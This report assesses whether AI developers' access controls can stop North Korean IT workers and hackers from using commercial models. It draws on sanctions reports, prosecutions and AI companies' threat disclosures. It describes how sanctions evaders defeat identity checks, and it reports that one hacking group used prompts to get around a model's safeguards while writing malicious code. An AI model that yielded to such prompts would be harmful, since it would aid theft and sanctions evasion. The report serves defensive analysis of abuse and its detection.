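# Can access controls keep sanctioned states from using commercial AI? The evidence from North Korea

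## North Korea, sanctions and the ways to reach a commercial AI model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on computers they control and sell access to them over the internet. An access control is any measure an AI developer uses to decide who may use its models. Developers use these controls partly to refuse service to sanctioned states, meaning countries with which US persons may do little or no business without a licence, such as North Korea and Iran. Russia and China face narrower restrictions.

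North Korea is the hardest documented test of access controls on commercial AI. For years the state has run what officials call an IT worker scheme, placing its programmers in remote jobs abroad under false identities to earn money for the government. Its hackers also steal cryptocurrency. Both activities depend on deceiving employers, freelance sites and banks about who they are dealing with, and an AI company usually asks a new user for much less proof of identity than a bank does.

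### What the sanctions forbid

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, over its nuclear and missile programmes, and tightened them sharply in 2017. Resolution 2397, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017), limits North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea may not export food, machinery, electrical equipment or wood, and other countries may not sell it industrial machinery, vehicles or metals.

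Paragraph 8 of the resolution required every UN member to send home all North Koreans earning income in its jurisdiction, along with the officials who monitor them, within 24 months, by December 2019. The only exceptions are people who are also nationals of the host country and those protected from return by refugee or human rights law. Resolution 2375, adopted earlier the same year, had already barred governments from issuing work permits to North Koreans without a UN committee's approval. The Council's stated reason was that the wages help pay for weapons. US law goes further and bars American companies from most dealings with the country.

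A UN panel of experts used to track sanctions violations. After Russia vetoed the panel's mandate in 2024, as Newsday reported, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), now the main public source on how many North Koreans work abroad and where. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called the team's report on IT workers "one of the most comprehensive overviews" of the subject. But many of the figures come from unnamed member governments, and outsiders cannot check them.

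The worker ban works only where the host government wants it to, and by MSMT's account it has largely failed. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts the number of North Korean labourers of all kinds abroad at between 35,600 and 101,280, in at least 17 countries, more than six years after the deadline. China hosts 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000. China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 between 2023 and 2025, then took in about 10,000 new arrivals in the year to January 2026.

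### Why the state wants remote work and cryptocurrency

The North Korean government takes 80 to 90 percent of what its labourers abroad earn, so it has good reason to favour those who earn most. A labourer in Russia brings in about $7,500 a year. A programmer posted abroad averages about $10,000 a month, and the best earners reach $100,000, according to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The programmer may keep as little as 5 to 10 percent. Much of the rest goes to the organisation that owns the team, often a body that the UN has sanctioned for its part in the weapons programmes. When the US Treasury imposed new sanctions in October 2026, it described a team leader in Russia whose job was to monitor the programmers and make sure they met their earnings targets (Greig, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, 2026).

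MSMT estimates that IT workers earned North Korea $350 million to $800 million in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with its own headcount. Its country-by-country figures for early 2025 add up to roughly 1,600 to 3,100 IT workers. At an average of $10,000 a month each, they would gross about $200 million to $370 million a year, so only the top of that range reaches MSMT's estimate. Either there are more workers than MSMT counts, or they earn more than the average suggests. MSMT calls its count conservative, and a UN estimate from 2023 ran from 3,000 to 10,000 workers abroad. Nobody outside the scheme knows how many accounts with AI developers all these workers would need.

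Theft brings in more. MSMT attributes at least $1.19 billion of stolen cryptocurrency to North Korea in 2024. The US State Department put the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea for taking more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance on or about October 29, 2026, far more than the total for either earlier year (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, 2026). The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs counts $7.4 billion for the year up to October 30 in *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026). Cryptocurrency issuers and one network's security council froze nearly $2.7 billion after the Binance theft, so not all of this money can be spent.

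IT work and theft place different demands on an access control. IT work brings in many small incomes, so blocking half the workers might well do about half as much good as blocking all of them. Most of the money from theft comes from a few large attacks. By TRM Labs' count, five attacks account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion stolen since 2017. If the success of an attack that large ever depended on a model, the attackers would need only one account that got past the control.

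### Four kinds of user

A North Korean IT worker wants roughly the same help from a model as any remote programmer, plus help posing as someone else. In March 2026, Microsoft described these workers using AI to study job advertisements, write CVs, translate messages, answer technical questions and compose replies to colleagues. Most of these requests would look innocent to the model's developer, because millions of office workers make the same ones. A middling model is good enough for much of this work, but the worker needs it every day and may need it under several names at once.

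Hacking units are a smaller group of users and need more from a model. Most of North Korea's hacking expertise is in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, its main foreign intelligence service. The bureau's units can use a model to write convincing lures in a foreign language, research known software flaws and debug malicious code. Both a model's capability and its safeguards matter to them, since a developer may train a model to refuse such help. MSMT reports that TraderTraitor, the group behind several of the largest thefts, had obtained accounts for ChatGPT and, in 2025, for the Chinese model DeepSeek. The FBI has also linked the Binance theft to the TraderTraitor campaign. The accounts show that a unit of this kind already seeks access to models from developers in more than one country, though they don't prove that a model contributed to any theft.

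A state research institute, by contrast, would want sustained help with physics, chemistry or engineering from a strong model, and would want to keep its questions secret. The obvious example is the Second Academy of Natural Sciences, which the UN has sanctioned for its role in the weapons programmes. MSMT traced a team of IT workers in Laos to the academy's foreign affairs bureau. The team earned over $2.5 million between mid-2019 and mid-2024, almost certainly through accounts with American payment companies. The case shows that the academy's scientists have colleagues who could get them access to a commercial model, but not that the scientists have used one.

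Almost nobody in North Korea outside a small, supervised group can reach the global internet, and most people with a computer or phone can use only a closed domestic network. A developer that blocks the country therefore deprives ordinary citizens of very little. In Iran, by contrast, many ordinary people are online, so a block affects them as well as the state.

These categories describe needs, and one team can have several of them. The Ryugyong Technology Company belongs to the Munitions Industry Department, and in 2025 its IT workers held jobs at more than eight foreign companies under false names. MSMT also found that people at Ryugyong had diagrams of missile guidance circuits and were trying to buy drone parts. An AI developer that concluded such a team's account belonged to a freelance web programmer would be right but would miss the more dangerous use.

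### Where the users are

MSMT estimates that in early 2025 there were 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers in China, 450 to 1,200 in North Korea, 150 to 300 in Russia and 20 to 40 in Laos. Four African countries had a handful each, and Cambodia had an unknown number. Russia was preparing to take 350 to 1,800 more during 2025, many of them on student visas. The pattern has held since, and the Treasury's targets in October 2026 included an organisation with workers in North Korea and Russia (The Korea Times, *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses*, 2026). Some hackers also work abroad, commonly under the names of front companies.

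So a developer that refused only connections from North Korea would miss more than half of the IT workers, at the low end of MSMT's range. Some US developers also refuse connections from China and Russia. That would close the gap if the workers connected openly, but it helps less in practice because they have to hide their location to keep their jobs. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, a report named after the company's label for the scheme, describes how they disguise their network connections and rely on facilitators, people outside North Korea who lend an identity, address, account or bank connection. Some facilitators keep a laptop farm, a home or office full of employers' computers that the workers operate from abroad. A worker who uses an AI model on such a computer appears to the developer to be where the computer is.

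Location still affects how easily the work can be disrupted. Workers abroad have more reliable internet and can deal with banks and facilitators directly. Workers in North Korea can earn about as much, and Chinese and Russian telecommunications companies have been expanding the country's internet connection. But MSMT judges that home-based workers rely more on facilitators and are therefore easier to disrupt. A control that catches facilitators should therefore hurt teams in Pyongyang more than teams in Shenyang. The UN's remedy, repatriation, does not affect workers who are already in North Korea.

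### Routes to a model

A person can reach a commercial model in six main ways, and the developer learns something different about the user in each.

| Route | How it works | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The user signs up on a website or phone and types questions | Sign-up details, apparent location, any payment details, the conversations |
| API | A program sends requests with an API key, a secret string that charges them to the key's owner | Who owns the key and what the program sends |
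| Cloud platform | The customer rents the model from a large cloud company, alongside storage and servers | Often only what the cloud company collects and shares |
| Employer's licence | A worker uses an account that the employer pays for | The employer's identity, and perhaps the name on the worker's account |
| Reseller | An intermediary, authorised or not, sells access | The intermediary, and sometimes little about its customers |
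| Downloaded weights | The user copies the files of an open-weight model and runs them without the developer | Almost nothing after the download |

A proxy service is an unauthorised reseller that passes its customers' requests through a pool of accounts, so the developer sees those accounts rather than the individual customers.

Access through an employer's licence is difficult for AI developers to prevent. A North Korean hired under a false name by an American company gets the company's AI tools along with the laptop. The company is a genuine customer and would pass any ownership or sanctions check. The worker deceived the employer at the job interview, in which the AI developer had no part.

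### The controls, and what counts as success

Developers can use several controls against these routes. A country block refuses users who appear to be in an unsupported region, meaning a country where the developer does not offer its service, either because the law forbids it or because the developer chooses not to. An ownership restriction refuses companies whose owners are in such a region, wherever the companies operate. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks establish who a customer is and compare the name with sanctions lists, before or during service. Account monitoring checks for misuse and for indicators (technical traces, such as an email or network address, that link an account to a known actor), and leads to bans. Reseller rules and the protection of API keys are meant to prevent strangers from using a customer's access. A vetted-access programme limits a model or a capability to customers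 the developer has approved in advance. A developer can also decline to publish a model's weights, since none of the other controls restricts a user who has the files.

Access controls can be useful even though some North Koreans can get round nearly any of them, given time and a willing facilitator. A control may exclude a user altogether. It may delay access, which is most useful when the newest models are far ahead of the ones already in reach. It may make access more expensive or increase the work of maintaining false accounts. It may limit the user to weaker models. It may also expose the user, because having to provide a document, a payment card or a steady record of requests leaves evidence that investigators can use for attribution, the judgement of who is behind an account.

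A case from payments shows that controls can hinder a user without excluding it. Amnokgang, a North Korean company with IT workers in Russia, collected their earnings through an online payment service that repeatedly blocked its payments and suspended its accounts. In mid-2024, MSMT reports, a collaborator in Vietnam opened an account for the company at an American financial institution, with an Argentine listed as the beneficiary. The United States sanctioned Amnokgang in March 2026 and, in October, two Russians whom it accused of laundering the company's money, Greig reported. The payment service's controls failed to exclude the company, but they delayed it and pushed it towards outside helpers, which gave investigators more people they could find.

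The evidence on AI accounts is lopsided in the same way. Developers publish threat-disruption reports, which describe the misuse they found and the users they banned. These reports are good evidence of exposure but much weaker evidence of exclusion or delay, because developers have no case to report when a user gives up at the sign-up page or goes unnoticed.

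## How North Korean workers pass identity checks

Court and sanctions records fill part of this gap, because American prosecutors have explained in detail how some North Korean workers passed identity checks. These records have their own bias, because they cover schemes that worked for a while and then collapsed, and hardly ever cover applicants whom recruiters rejected.

Workers rarely arrange the deception alone. According to MSMT, each team has a manager who must make sure that every member has identity documents and payment accounts and earns at least $10,000 a month. One manager in Russia set targets ranging from $3,500 to $100,000. 38 North cites MSMT's estimate that a worker typically earns between $3,500 and $10,000 a month, which suggests that many miss the $10,000 minimum.

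The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, a notice of March 12, 2026, puts the scheme's 2024 revenue at nearly $800 million. That is the top of MSMT's range, and MSMT thinks revenue fell modestly from the year before. MSMT counts 1,000 to 2,000 workers abroad in early 2025, while one of its member governments believes there may have been 3,000 in 2021, plus 1,000 inside North Korea. But a member government reports that the number of teams abroad is still growing, so the apparent fall in workers may come from different ways of counting.

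### Obtaining an identity

A team can invent a person, steal the details of a real one, or pay somebody to lend theirs.

Workers who invent an identity usually mix real details with made-up ones and add a portrait, sometimes one generated by AI. MSMT found workers in the Chinese border city of Dandong who put their own faces onto images of Chinese identity cards they had found online, then looked up the cards' real owners and copied their work histories. Since at least 2021, a forger in Pakistan has supplied other workers with passports and driving licences, as well as bank statements, utility bills and diplomas that make an identity more convincing. Such documents can get past a freelance site whose reviewers see only an image and cannot check it against the issuing government's records.

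A worker who uses a stolen identity can give a recruiter the name, date of birth and social security number of a real American. When the recruiter looks these up, they match that person's history, but the match doesn't show that the applicant is the same person.

Some North Korean workers use identities that other people willingly lend them. Japanese investigators found in 2025 that several people had given a North Korean worker their driving licence data and account details. The worker opened an account with a crowdsourcing company in their names and did the jobs. The clients' money went to the lenders, who kept a commission and sent the rest abroad. MSMT reports that one facilitator in Argentina created and maintained more than 20 payment accounts for two North Korean workers. The accounts were registered to a network of people, mostly Argentines, whom the facilitator paid. When a company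 asked a security question or asked for a document, the facilitator relayed the request between the worker and the account's registered owner.

The trade in identities is most organised in Ukraine. Since 2023 North Korean workers appear to have used Ukrainian identities more often than those of any other country except the United States and China. MSMT suspects that they were exploiting the goodwill of Western companies after Russia's invasion. Some of the Ukrainians had their identities stolen, but others sold their details to brokers, who look for people in urgent need of income. Promoters of the business describe the customers as Chinese and say that helping them breaks no law, so people who lend their identities may not know that North Korea is involved. The promoters also advise brokers to keep paying these lenders every month, in case a website asks for verification again.

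How much a stricter check would help depends on how the worker obtained the identity. A careful enough reviewer can detect a false document because it contains something untrue, such as an altered photograph or a number that the government never issued. The details of a stolen identity are correct, so a reviewer who checks only those will miss the fraud, but one who compares a live face with the photograph on the genuine document should notice it. When a real person lends their identity, the document is genuine, the face matches, and the owner is there to answer questions. Better inspection of documents and faces cannot uncover this deception, which concerns who will use the account afterward.

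Lending is limited by the number of people willing to do it. MSMT reports that brokers have saturated the Ukrainian market and have begun recruiting in Poland and looking for lenders in the United States. They particularly want people who have never registered for online accounts, presumably because websites refuse or question a second account in the same name. So even a check that a lender can pass reduces the number of people left to recruit. Each lender also knows who paid them and can be found by the police.

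### Documents and an online history

Clients want to see experience as well as a name and a document, and North Korean workers often have it. A team in Laos based its CVs on freelance projects its members had completed, according to MSMT. Others invent experience they lack. Mandiant, Google's cyber-investigation business, found one worker who ran at least 12 personas in Europe and the United States in late 2024 and used some of them to vouch for others. A reference check won't catch this if the recruiter contacts the referee using details the applicant supplied.

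Workers can skip the early stages by taking over an account that somebody else has opened and verified. The freelance site checked identity only once, at registration, so it never checked the worker who now uses the account.

Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian from Kyiv, ran a website that helped IT workers overseas buy or rent stolen identities, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. From 2021, the workers used these identities to find jobs through freelance platforms in California and Pennsylvania, and 40 American companies hired them. Didenko managed as many as 871 identities. CyberScoop reported that he had created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts with freelance sites, money transmitters, email providers and social networks.

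According to MSMT, Didenko supported at least 300 North Korean workers. If they were his only customers, each had up to three identities and about eight accounts. An AI developer should therefore expect many more accounts than workers, and losing one account to a ban may be only a small setback for its user.

The Justice Department seized the website in May 2024 and diverted its visitors to the FBI. Polish authorities arrested Didenko and extradited him to the United States that December. He pleaded guilty in November 2025 to wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 60 months in prison.

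### The interview and the background check

In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that teaches other firms' staff to recognise online deception, found that it had hired a North Korean as a principal software engineer. Its founder published an account within days, *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024). The human resources team had held four separate video interviews and confirmed that the applicant looked like the photograph on the application. The team had also verified references and run a background check, which came back clear.

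The background check failed because the applicant was using the valid identity of a real American with a clean record. The interviews failed because the interviewers compared the applicant's face with a photograph the applicant had supplied, a stock picture altered with AI. No one established that the person on the screen was the American in the records. Sjouwerman later judged the background check inadequate, noted that the names used had been inconsistent, and warned against relying on references by email alone.

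KnowBe4 caught the worker because the laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. Its security staff saw suspicious activity at 9:55 one evening and contacted the new employee, who offered an excuse about fixing a slow router and then stopped responding. They cut the machine off at about 10:20. The company restricts what new staff can access and says it lost no data. A worker who only did the job and collected the salary would not have set off that alarm.

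The KnowBe4 case is now more than two years old, and interviews have become less reliable since. In July 2026 several governments warned in *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*, published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, that workers are increasingly likely to have a third party open their accounts, take part in job interviews and even meet a client in person to win trust. The governments urge online platforms to review documents strictly and to require in-person interviews. The U.S. Justice Department has also published an FBI appeal to companies to vet remote workers better. An in-person interview would probably have stopped the applicant at KnowBe4, but it does much less against a hired stand-in, because the person who turns up matches the documents.

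### The laptop and the address

If an employer mails a laptop to an American address and then sees it connect from there, the new employee appears to live in America. Christina Chapman created this false impression for North Korean workers by receiving their company laptops and connecting them from her home in Arizona from October 2020 to October 2023.

Chapman hosted employers' laptops for workers overseas and filled out identity forms to make it seem that the workers were in the United States, Fortune (2025) reported. Photographs from the 2023 raid showed laptops labeled with the company and stolen identity that went with each. Agents seized more than 90 laptops. Chapman had shipped another 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025).

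The scheme used 68 stolen identities to defraud 309 American businesses and two foreign ones. (The U.S. Justice Department's earlier *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme* puts the number of identities at "more than 70".) The workers received more than $17.1 million, or about $250,000 per identity. Over three years, that is roughly $7,000 a month per identity, in the middle of the range MSMT considers typical. On average, each identity was used for more than four jobs.

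Several checks had to fail for this to go on for three years. Chapman's associates often found jobs through staffing agencies, so the agency and the employer may each have relied on the other's vetting. They also sent false information to the Department of Homeland Security on more than 100 occasions. The department helps employers confirm that new staff may legally work in the country, but a check against government records would not have flagged a real American's name and number. The workers also tried to get jobs at two federal agencies and generally failed. Officials do not explain why, but federal agencies usually vet new staff more fully than private companies do.

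The employers' location check correctly placed the laptop and its internet connection in Arizona, but it could not show that the person typing was elsewhere. An employer could have discovered this only by looking for signs of remote control on the laptop itself, as Sjouwerman now advises. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison and ordered her to forfeit about $285,000 that was due to the North Koreans and to pay a further $176,850.

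More recent farms may be smaller. In September 2026, federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, fewer than five per home on average (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). A company that looks for many accounts at one address would have spotted Chapman's house more easily than most of these homes. But one operation does not establish a trend, and MSMT describes Ukrainian brokers who rent offices with more than 50 machines running at once.

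In October, the Justice Department announced the Texas seizures along with the arrest of two Americans accused of helping North Korean workers steal identities and get jobs (The Straits Times' *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown* (2026)). Prosecutors say the pair helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states. The department has not said whether the pair were connected to the homes in Texas.

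Many workers can depend on a single facilitator. Didenko paid people in Virginia, Tennessee and California to host computers and was involved in at least three laptop farms. Soon after his arrest, North Korean workers lost jobs at at least two American companies because they could no longer access the laptops. If Didenko's 300 or more customers were all active at once, he was supporting about a tenth to a fifth of the IT workers MSMT counted in early 2025.

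### Getting paid

Chapman received many of the workers' wages. Some employers paid by direct deposit into her bank accounts, and she forged the signatures on payroll cheques made out to the stolen identities. Much of the income was recorded under the victims' names for tax and social security, which left more than 70 Americans with false tax liabilities. Because each salary was matched to a real name and number, the authorities would discover the error only if a victim questioned the tax bill.

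In the simplest version of this, a worker steals one person's identity and borrows another's bank account. A payroll department could stop it by refusing to pay into an account that is not in the employee's name. MSMT recommends that employers check bank details against identity documents, and the IC3 alert describes a mismatch as a warning sign. This check would not have worked against the Japanese lenders, who supplied both the identity and the account.

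Banks and payment companies carry out their own checks. Didenko's service let workers avoid visiting an American bank by connecting them to money transmitters that would send their earnings to accounts abroad. Even so, Amnokgang's payments were not the only ones blocked. MSMT reported in October 2025 that Western payment platforms had closed workers' accounts and delayed or blocked their wages over the previous year. Partly for that reason, more workers now ask to be paid in cryptocurrency. This change in behaviour is some of the clearest evidence that account closures hinder the workers.

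Some workers have also started to register companies. MSMT knows of at least two front companies that North Korean IT workers have set up in the United States since 2024. A team in China used one of them to win contracts from a Serbian company and collected the money at an American bank. Greig reported that prosecutors in the October 2026 indictment describe an uncharged American as running a shell company for the scheme. A client who looks up such a company will find a valid registration, but won't learn who controls it without asking about its owners and the people behind them.

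### Moving the money home

Facilitators keep only a small part of the money they handle. In a Georgia case in which a court sentenced three of them, the vast majority of the money from American companies went to the IT workers overseas, according to the U.S. Justice Department (2026). Such earnings then usually reach North Korea through cryptocurrency traders or Chinese banks.

North Korean IT workers in China often use bank accounts in Chinese citizens' names, so the bank checks the identity of an ordinary local customer. In late 2023, a North Korean bank official in Shenyang used payment cards from Chinese banks to process nearly $4 million for North Koreans, including an IT worker. An MSMT member government gave China the official's passport details, addresses and account information in 2024, but he was still moving money in early 2025. Better identification would not have helped, because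 the Chinese authorities already had his name and apparently did not stop him.

On March 12, 2026, the U.S. Treasury Department sanctioned six people and two companies from several such networks, based in North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain. One company, Amnokgang, also traded in military technology. Nguyen Quang Viet ran the other, in Vietnam, and used it to convert about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025, including pay for Amnokgang's workers. MSMT described what appears to be the same arrangement and traced nearly 15 percent of the money directly to those workers.

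Do Phi Khanh, another of the six, acted as a proxy for Kim Se Un, a North Korean already under US sanctions for procuring nuclear goods. The Treasury believes Do probably let Kim use his identity to open bank accounts and launder IT workers' earnings. Hoang Van Nguyen also helped Kim with bank accounts and cryptocurrency. The other three belonged to a network around Boten in Laos, where Yun Song Guk led a group of freelance IT workers. Hoang Minh Quang took part in several dozen transactions with Yun totaling more than $70,000, and York Louis Celestino Herrera worked with Yun on freelance contracts.

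Sanctions screening catches people whom investigators have already identified, so it misses a facilitator who is new to the work. Nguyen had started converting money almost three years before the Treasury acted. Until it did, a company that screened Nguyen's or Do's name would not have gotten a match from this listing.

Amnokgang also used more than one launderer. Greig reported that the two Russians whom the Treasury sanctioned in October 2026 each handled about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency, one since 2024 and the other since January 2025. At least one of them was therefore working at the same time as Nguyen. Hackers also use launderers. An earlier notice, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions DPRK Bankers and Institutions Involved in Laundering Cybercrime Proceeds*, covers eight people and two institutions that laundered money from both cybercrime and IT work.

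### The same patterns at an AI developer

Someone who wants to use an AI model needs an account, a plausible location and perhaps a means of payment, but doesn't have to pass an interview, receive a laptop or collect a salary as a remote worker would. A team that already keeps several identities for each worker has everything it needs. But the developer can see everything the account is used for, which a bank or a freelance site usually cannot.

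Some of the warning signs in the IC3 alert apply directly to AI customers, including several accounts opened with the same document, a customer whose name differs from the payer's, and one account used from many network addresses within a short time. Others are less useful, such as unnaturally long hours, which are suspicious in a freelancer but mean little in an API customer, whose programs may run day and night.

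The table sets each pattern beside the check it has defeated elsewhere and the control it would test at an AI developer.

| Pattern | Check it has passed or avoided | AI-developer control it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Forged or edited document | A freelance site's review of an image | KYC: inspection of the document |
| Stolen details of a real person | Background and right-to-work checks | KYC: comparison of a live face with a genuine document |
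| Lent identity, with the owner's help | Document, face and interview checks | Account monitoring after sign-up |
| Account that someone else opened and verified | A freelance site's check at registration | Account monitoring for a change of user; rules against resale |
| One worker with several personas | Reference checks | Account monitoring for indicators that accounts share |
| Laptop farm | Delivery address and network location | Country block |
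| Third party's bank account | Payroll and bank checks | KYC: comparison of the customer with the payer |
| Facilitator not yet on a sanctions list | Sanctions screening | KYC: repeated screening as lists change |
| Front company in a permitted country | Company registration | Ownership restriction |
| Job at a genuine company under a false name | The employer's hiring process | Vetted-access programme, if it covers the customer's own staff |

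## What North Korean users have been caught doing with AI models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have all reported AI model use by people who appear to work for North Korea. OpenAI and Anthropic run the models, so they can read what a user typed. Microsoft more often works from the emails, documents and malicious code that North Korean groups leave behind, and has to judge whether the groups used a model to help make them.

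### Getting and keeping a job

OpenAI's case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) covers the fraud from the first application to daily work. The users had OpenAI's models write CVs, online profiles and cover letters, often to match a particular advertisement. They also invented other people to serve as referees and to recommend the applicant. In interviews they appear to have used the models to answer technical and behavioural questions, although OpenAI did not see them use its speech tools. Once they seemed to have a job, they asked for code, help with faults and messages to colleagues. They also asked for excuses for avoiding video calls, logging in from unauthorised countries and working odd hours.

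Some of these requests would interest an investigator. The users drafted social media posts to recruit facilitators, people who would host a laptop at home or lend their identity for a background check. An employer or bank encounters a facilitator only after the recruitment has succeeded, but OpenAI had the recruitment posts on its own servers.

By June 2025 the work looked more like a business. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), another case study of the same name, distinguishes a core group from contractors whom the group seemed to have hired. The core operators tried to automate their CVs, generating each one from a job description, a list of skills and a persona. They asked about building software to track their applications, wrote what looked like advertisements for contractors in different parts of the world, and researched how to make a company laptop appear to be where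 the employer expected it. The contractors worked on the job applications and used ChatGPT to write to the core operators about their pay and the personas they were supposed to adopt.

Some operators appeared to be in Africa, posing as job applicants. They were probably local people, because MSMT found only a handful of North Korean IT workers in each of four African countries, though OpenAI could not establish anyone's nationality. Local contractors are hard to screen out with access controls because they can open accounts in a permitted country under their own names and answer every question truthfully, and only the work they do with the model connects them to a sanctioned state.

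The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). Anthropic had banned what it called a large number of accounts belonging to North Korean IT workers, and the report breaks down how they used its model, Claude. Frontend development, the parts of a website or app that people see, made up 61 percent of the activity. General programming and scripting made up 26 percent, interview preparation 10 percent, and backend development, the parts that run on a server, 3 percent. About 80 percent of the use was consistent with someone who already had a job.

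So these workers used Claude mostly to do paid work and much less to get it. But Anthropic does not say whether its percentages are of messages, conversations or accounts. If they are of messages, a few busy workers could account for much of the total.

### Whether the workers could manage without a model

Anthropic went further and claimed that the workers could not do their jobs without AI. It said they did not appear able to write code, debug it or even communicate professionally without Claude, yet they passed technical interviews and kept their employers satisfied. In Anthropic's simulated examples of their requests, a user asks how to use Outlook, what a database address means and what a colleague's emoticon means.

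Anthropic concluded from this that if a model can supply the skill, North Korea can staff its IT worker scheme with people who have much less training, and each of them can probably hold several jobs at once. The state used to train its programmers for years at places such as Kim Chaek University of Technology, which limited how many it could send out.

The workers may be more capable than their requests to Claude suggest. Anthropic sees only what they ask, not the work they do unaided, so a competent programmer who uses Claude only for unfamiliar tasks may look helpless. One of the simulated requests concerns setting up a data-streaming system on a cluster of servers, which many good frontend developers would have to look up. North Koreans also held such jobs before these models existed. Christina Chapman started hosting laptops for them in October 2020, two years before OpenAI released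 ChatGPT. The team in Laos that MSMT described had real freelance projects to list on its CVs.

If AI had removed the training bottleneck, the number of workers should be rising, but MSMT's figures are too inconsistent to show whether it is. The most likely interpretation is that models have made weak programmers employable and good ones faster, though we can't tell from Anthropic's data how many of the workers are weak.

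### Writing lures and malicious code

Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (February 2024) reports that the North Korean group Kimsuky, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, used a language model to research a publicly reported flaw in a Windows support tool. Microsoft observed this while studying hackers' use of language models with OpenAI.

A year later, a tip from another company led OpenAI to more accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes some as potentially associated with Kimsuky and others with APT38, a group known for financial theft. The users wanted help with code for breaking into computers remotely, scripts that disguise what a program does, and phishing messages for cryptocurrency investors and traders. OpenAI judged that the models either refused or offered nothing new.

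While debugging a program for Apple computers, one of these users revealed the web addresses where the group kept malicious files that security companies did not seem to know about. OpenAI passed the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now reliably detect the files. Blocking the hacker at sign-up would have denied them some debugging help, but it would also have left the files undiscovered for longer.

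OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes an October 2025 case in which Korean-speaking users split their work across accounts. Many accounts were active in the same short periods, and each seemed to stick to one task, such as converting a browser extension for Safari or configuring a Windows server. Some requests were plainly suspicious, such as those for scripts to extract saved passwords or for phishing emails that looked like messages from government bodies or financial companies. But many could have come from an honest programmer. Someone reviewing a single account might have seen nothing wrong, because the pattern showed only when OpenAI compared the accounts.

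OpenAI again found no sign that its models had given the users a capability they could not have got from public sources, and no evidence that ChatGPT had produced the malicious programs in the related attacks. Looking for new capabilities is a narrow test of harm because it leaves out the time hackers save by not having to search elsewhere, which Microsoft believes is most of what these groups gain.

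In March 2026 Microsoft reported that a group it calls Coral Sleet had used AI coding tools to write and rewrite malicious code. The group got some of that code by using prompts to get around a model's safeguards. It also used AI to build websites for fake companies, set up servers and test its attacks quickly. Microsoft had not yet seen hackers make large-scale use of AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

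### Microsoft's ranking of North Korean groups

By October 2026, Microsoft had ranked the most active groups by how far they had adopted AI, in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026). The scale has four stages, from "emerging" to "operationalized", which means a group uses AI throughout its workflow. IntelFusions' summary, *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), gives the rankings and some of the evidence. Microsoft's names for North Korean groups all end in "Sleet".

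| Stage | Group | What Microsoft observed | How sure it is that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operationalized | Jade Sleet (TraderTraitor) | Posed as recruiters for three fake companies in one week of June 2026 | Infers it from the speed and breadth of the campaign |
| Operationalized | Coral Sleet | Since April 2026, a routine for planting malicious code in private software projects | "Highly likely" |
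| Operationalized | Jasper Sleet (IT workers) | CVs, interview answers and personas that stay consistent | States it as fact |
| Accelerating | Onyx Sleet | Over 100 phishing documents in August and September 2026 | "Highly likely" |
| Accelerating | Sapphire Sleet (APT38) | Improved malware in an attack on Rust software in August 2026 | "Likely" |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet | Fake telecoms companies with tailored personas | IntelFusions gives no wording |
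| Accelerating | Pearl Sleet | Use of an open-source hacking agent, which Onyx Sleet also uses | States it as fact |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet (Kimsuky) | Voice and video that AI may have generated | "Possible" |

No group is still at the emerging stage, and Microsoft considers adoption high overall. It also judges that people still direct all of these operations. The ranking measures how widely a group uses AI rather than how much harm it does with it, so a group could rank at the top because it uses a chatbot for all its office work.

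Seven months earlier, on a podcast from Microsoft (2026), Greg Schlomer had named the IT workers and Coral Sleet as the earliest adopters. Schlomer explained that the IT worker scheme is decentralised and its teams have no common set of methods, so each can try whatever tools it likes. Schlomer contrasted them with groups such as Jade Sleet, which by October had joined them at the top. Either Jade Sleet caught up quickly or Microsoft began to see more of its activity.

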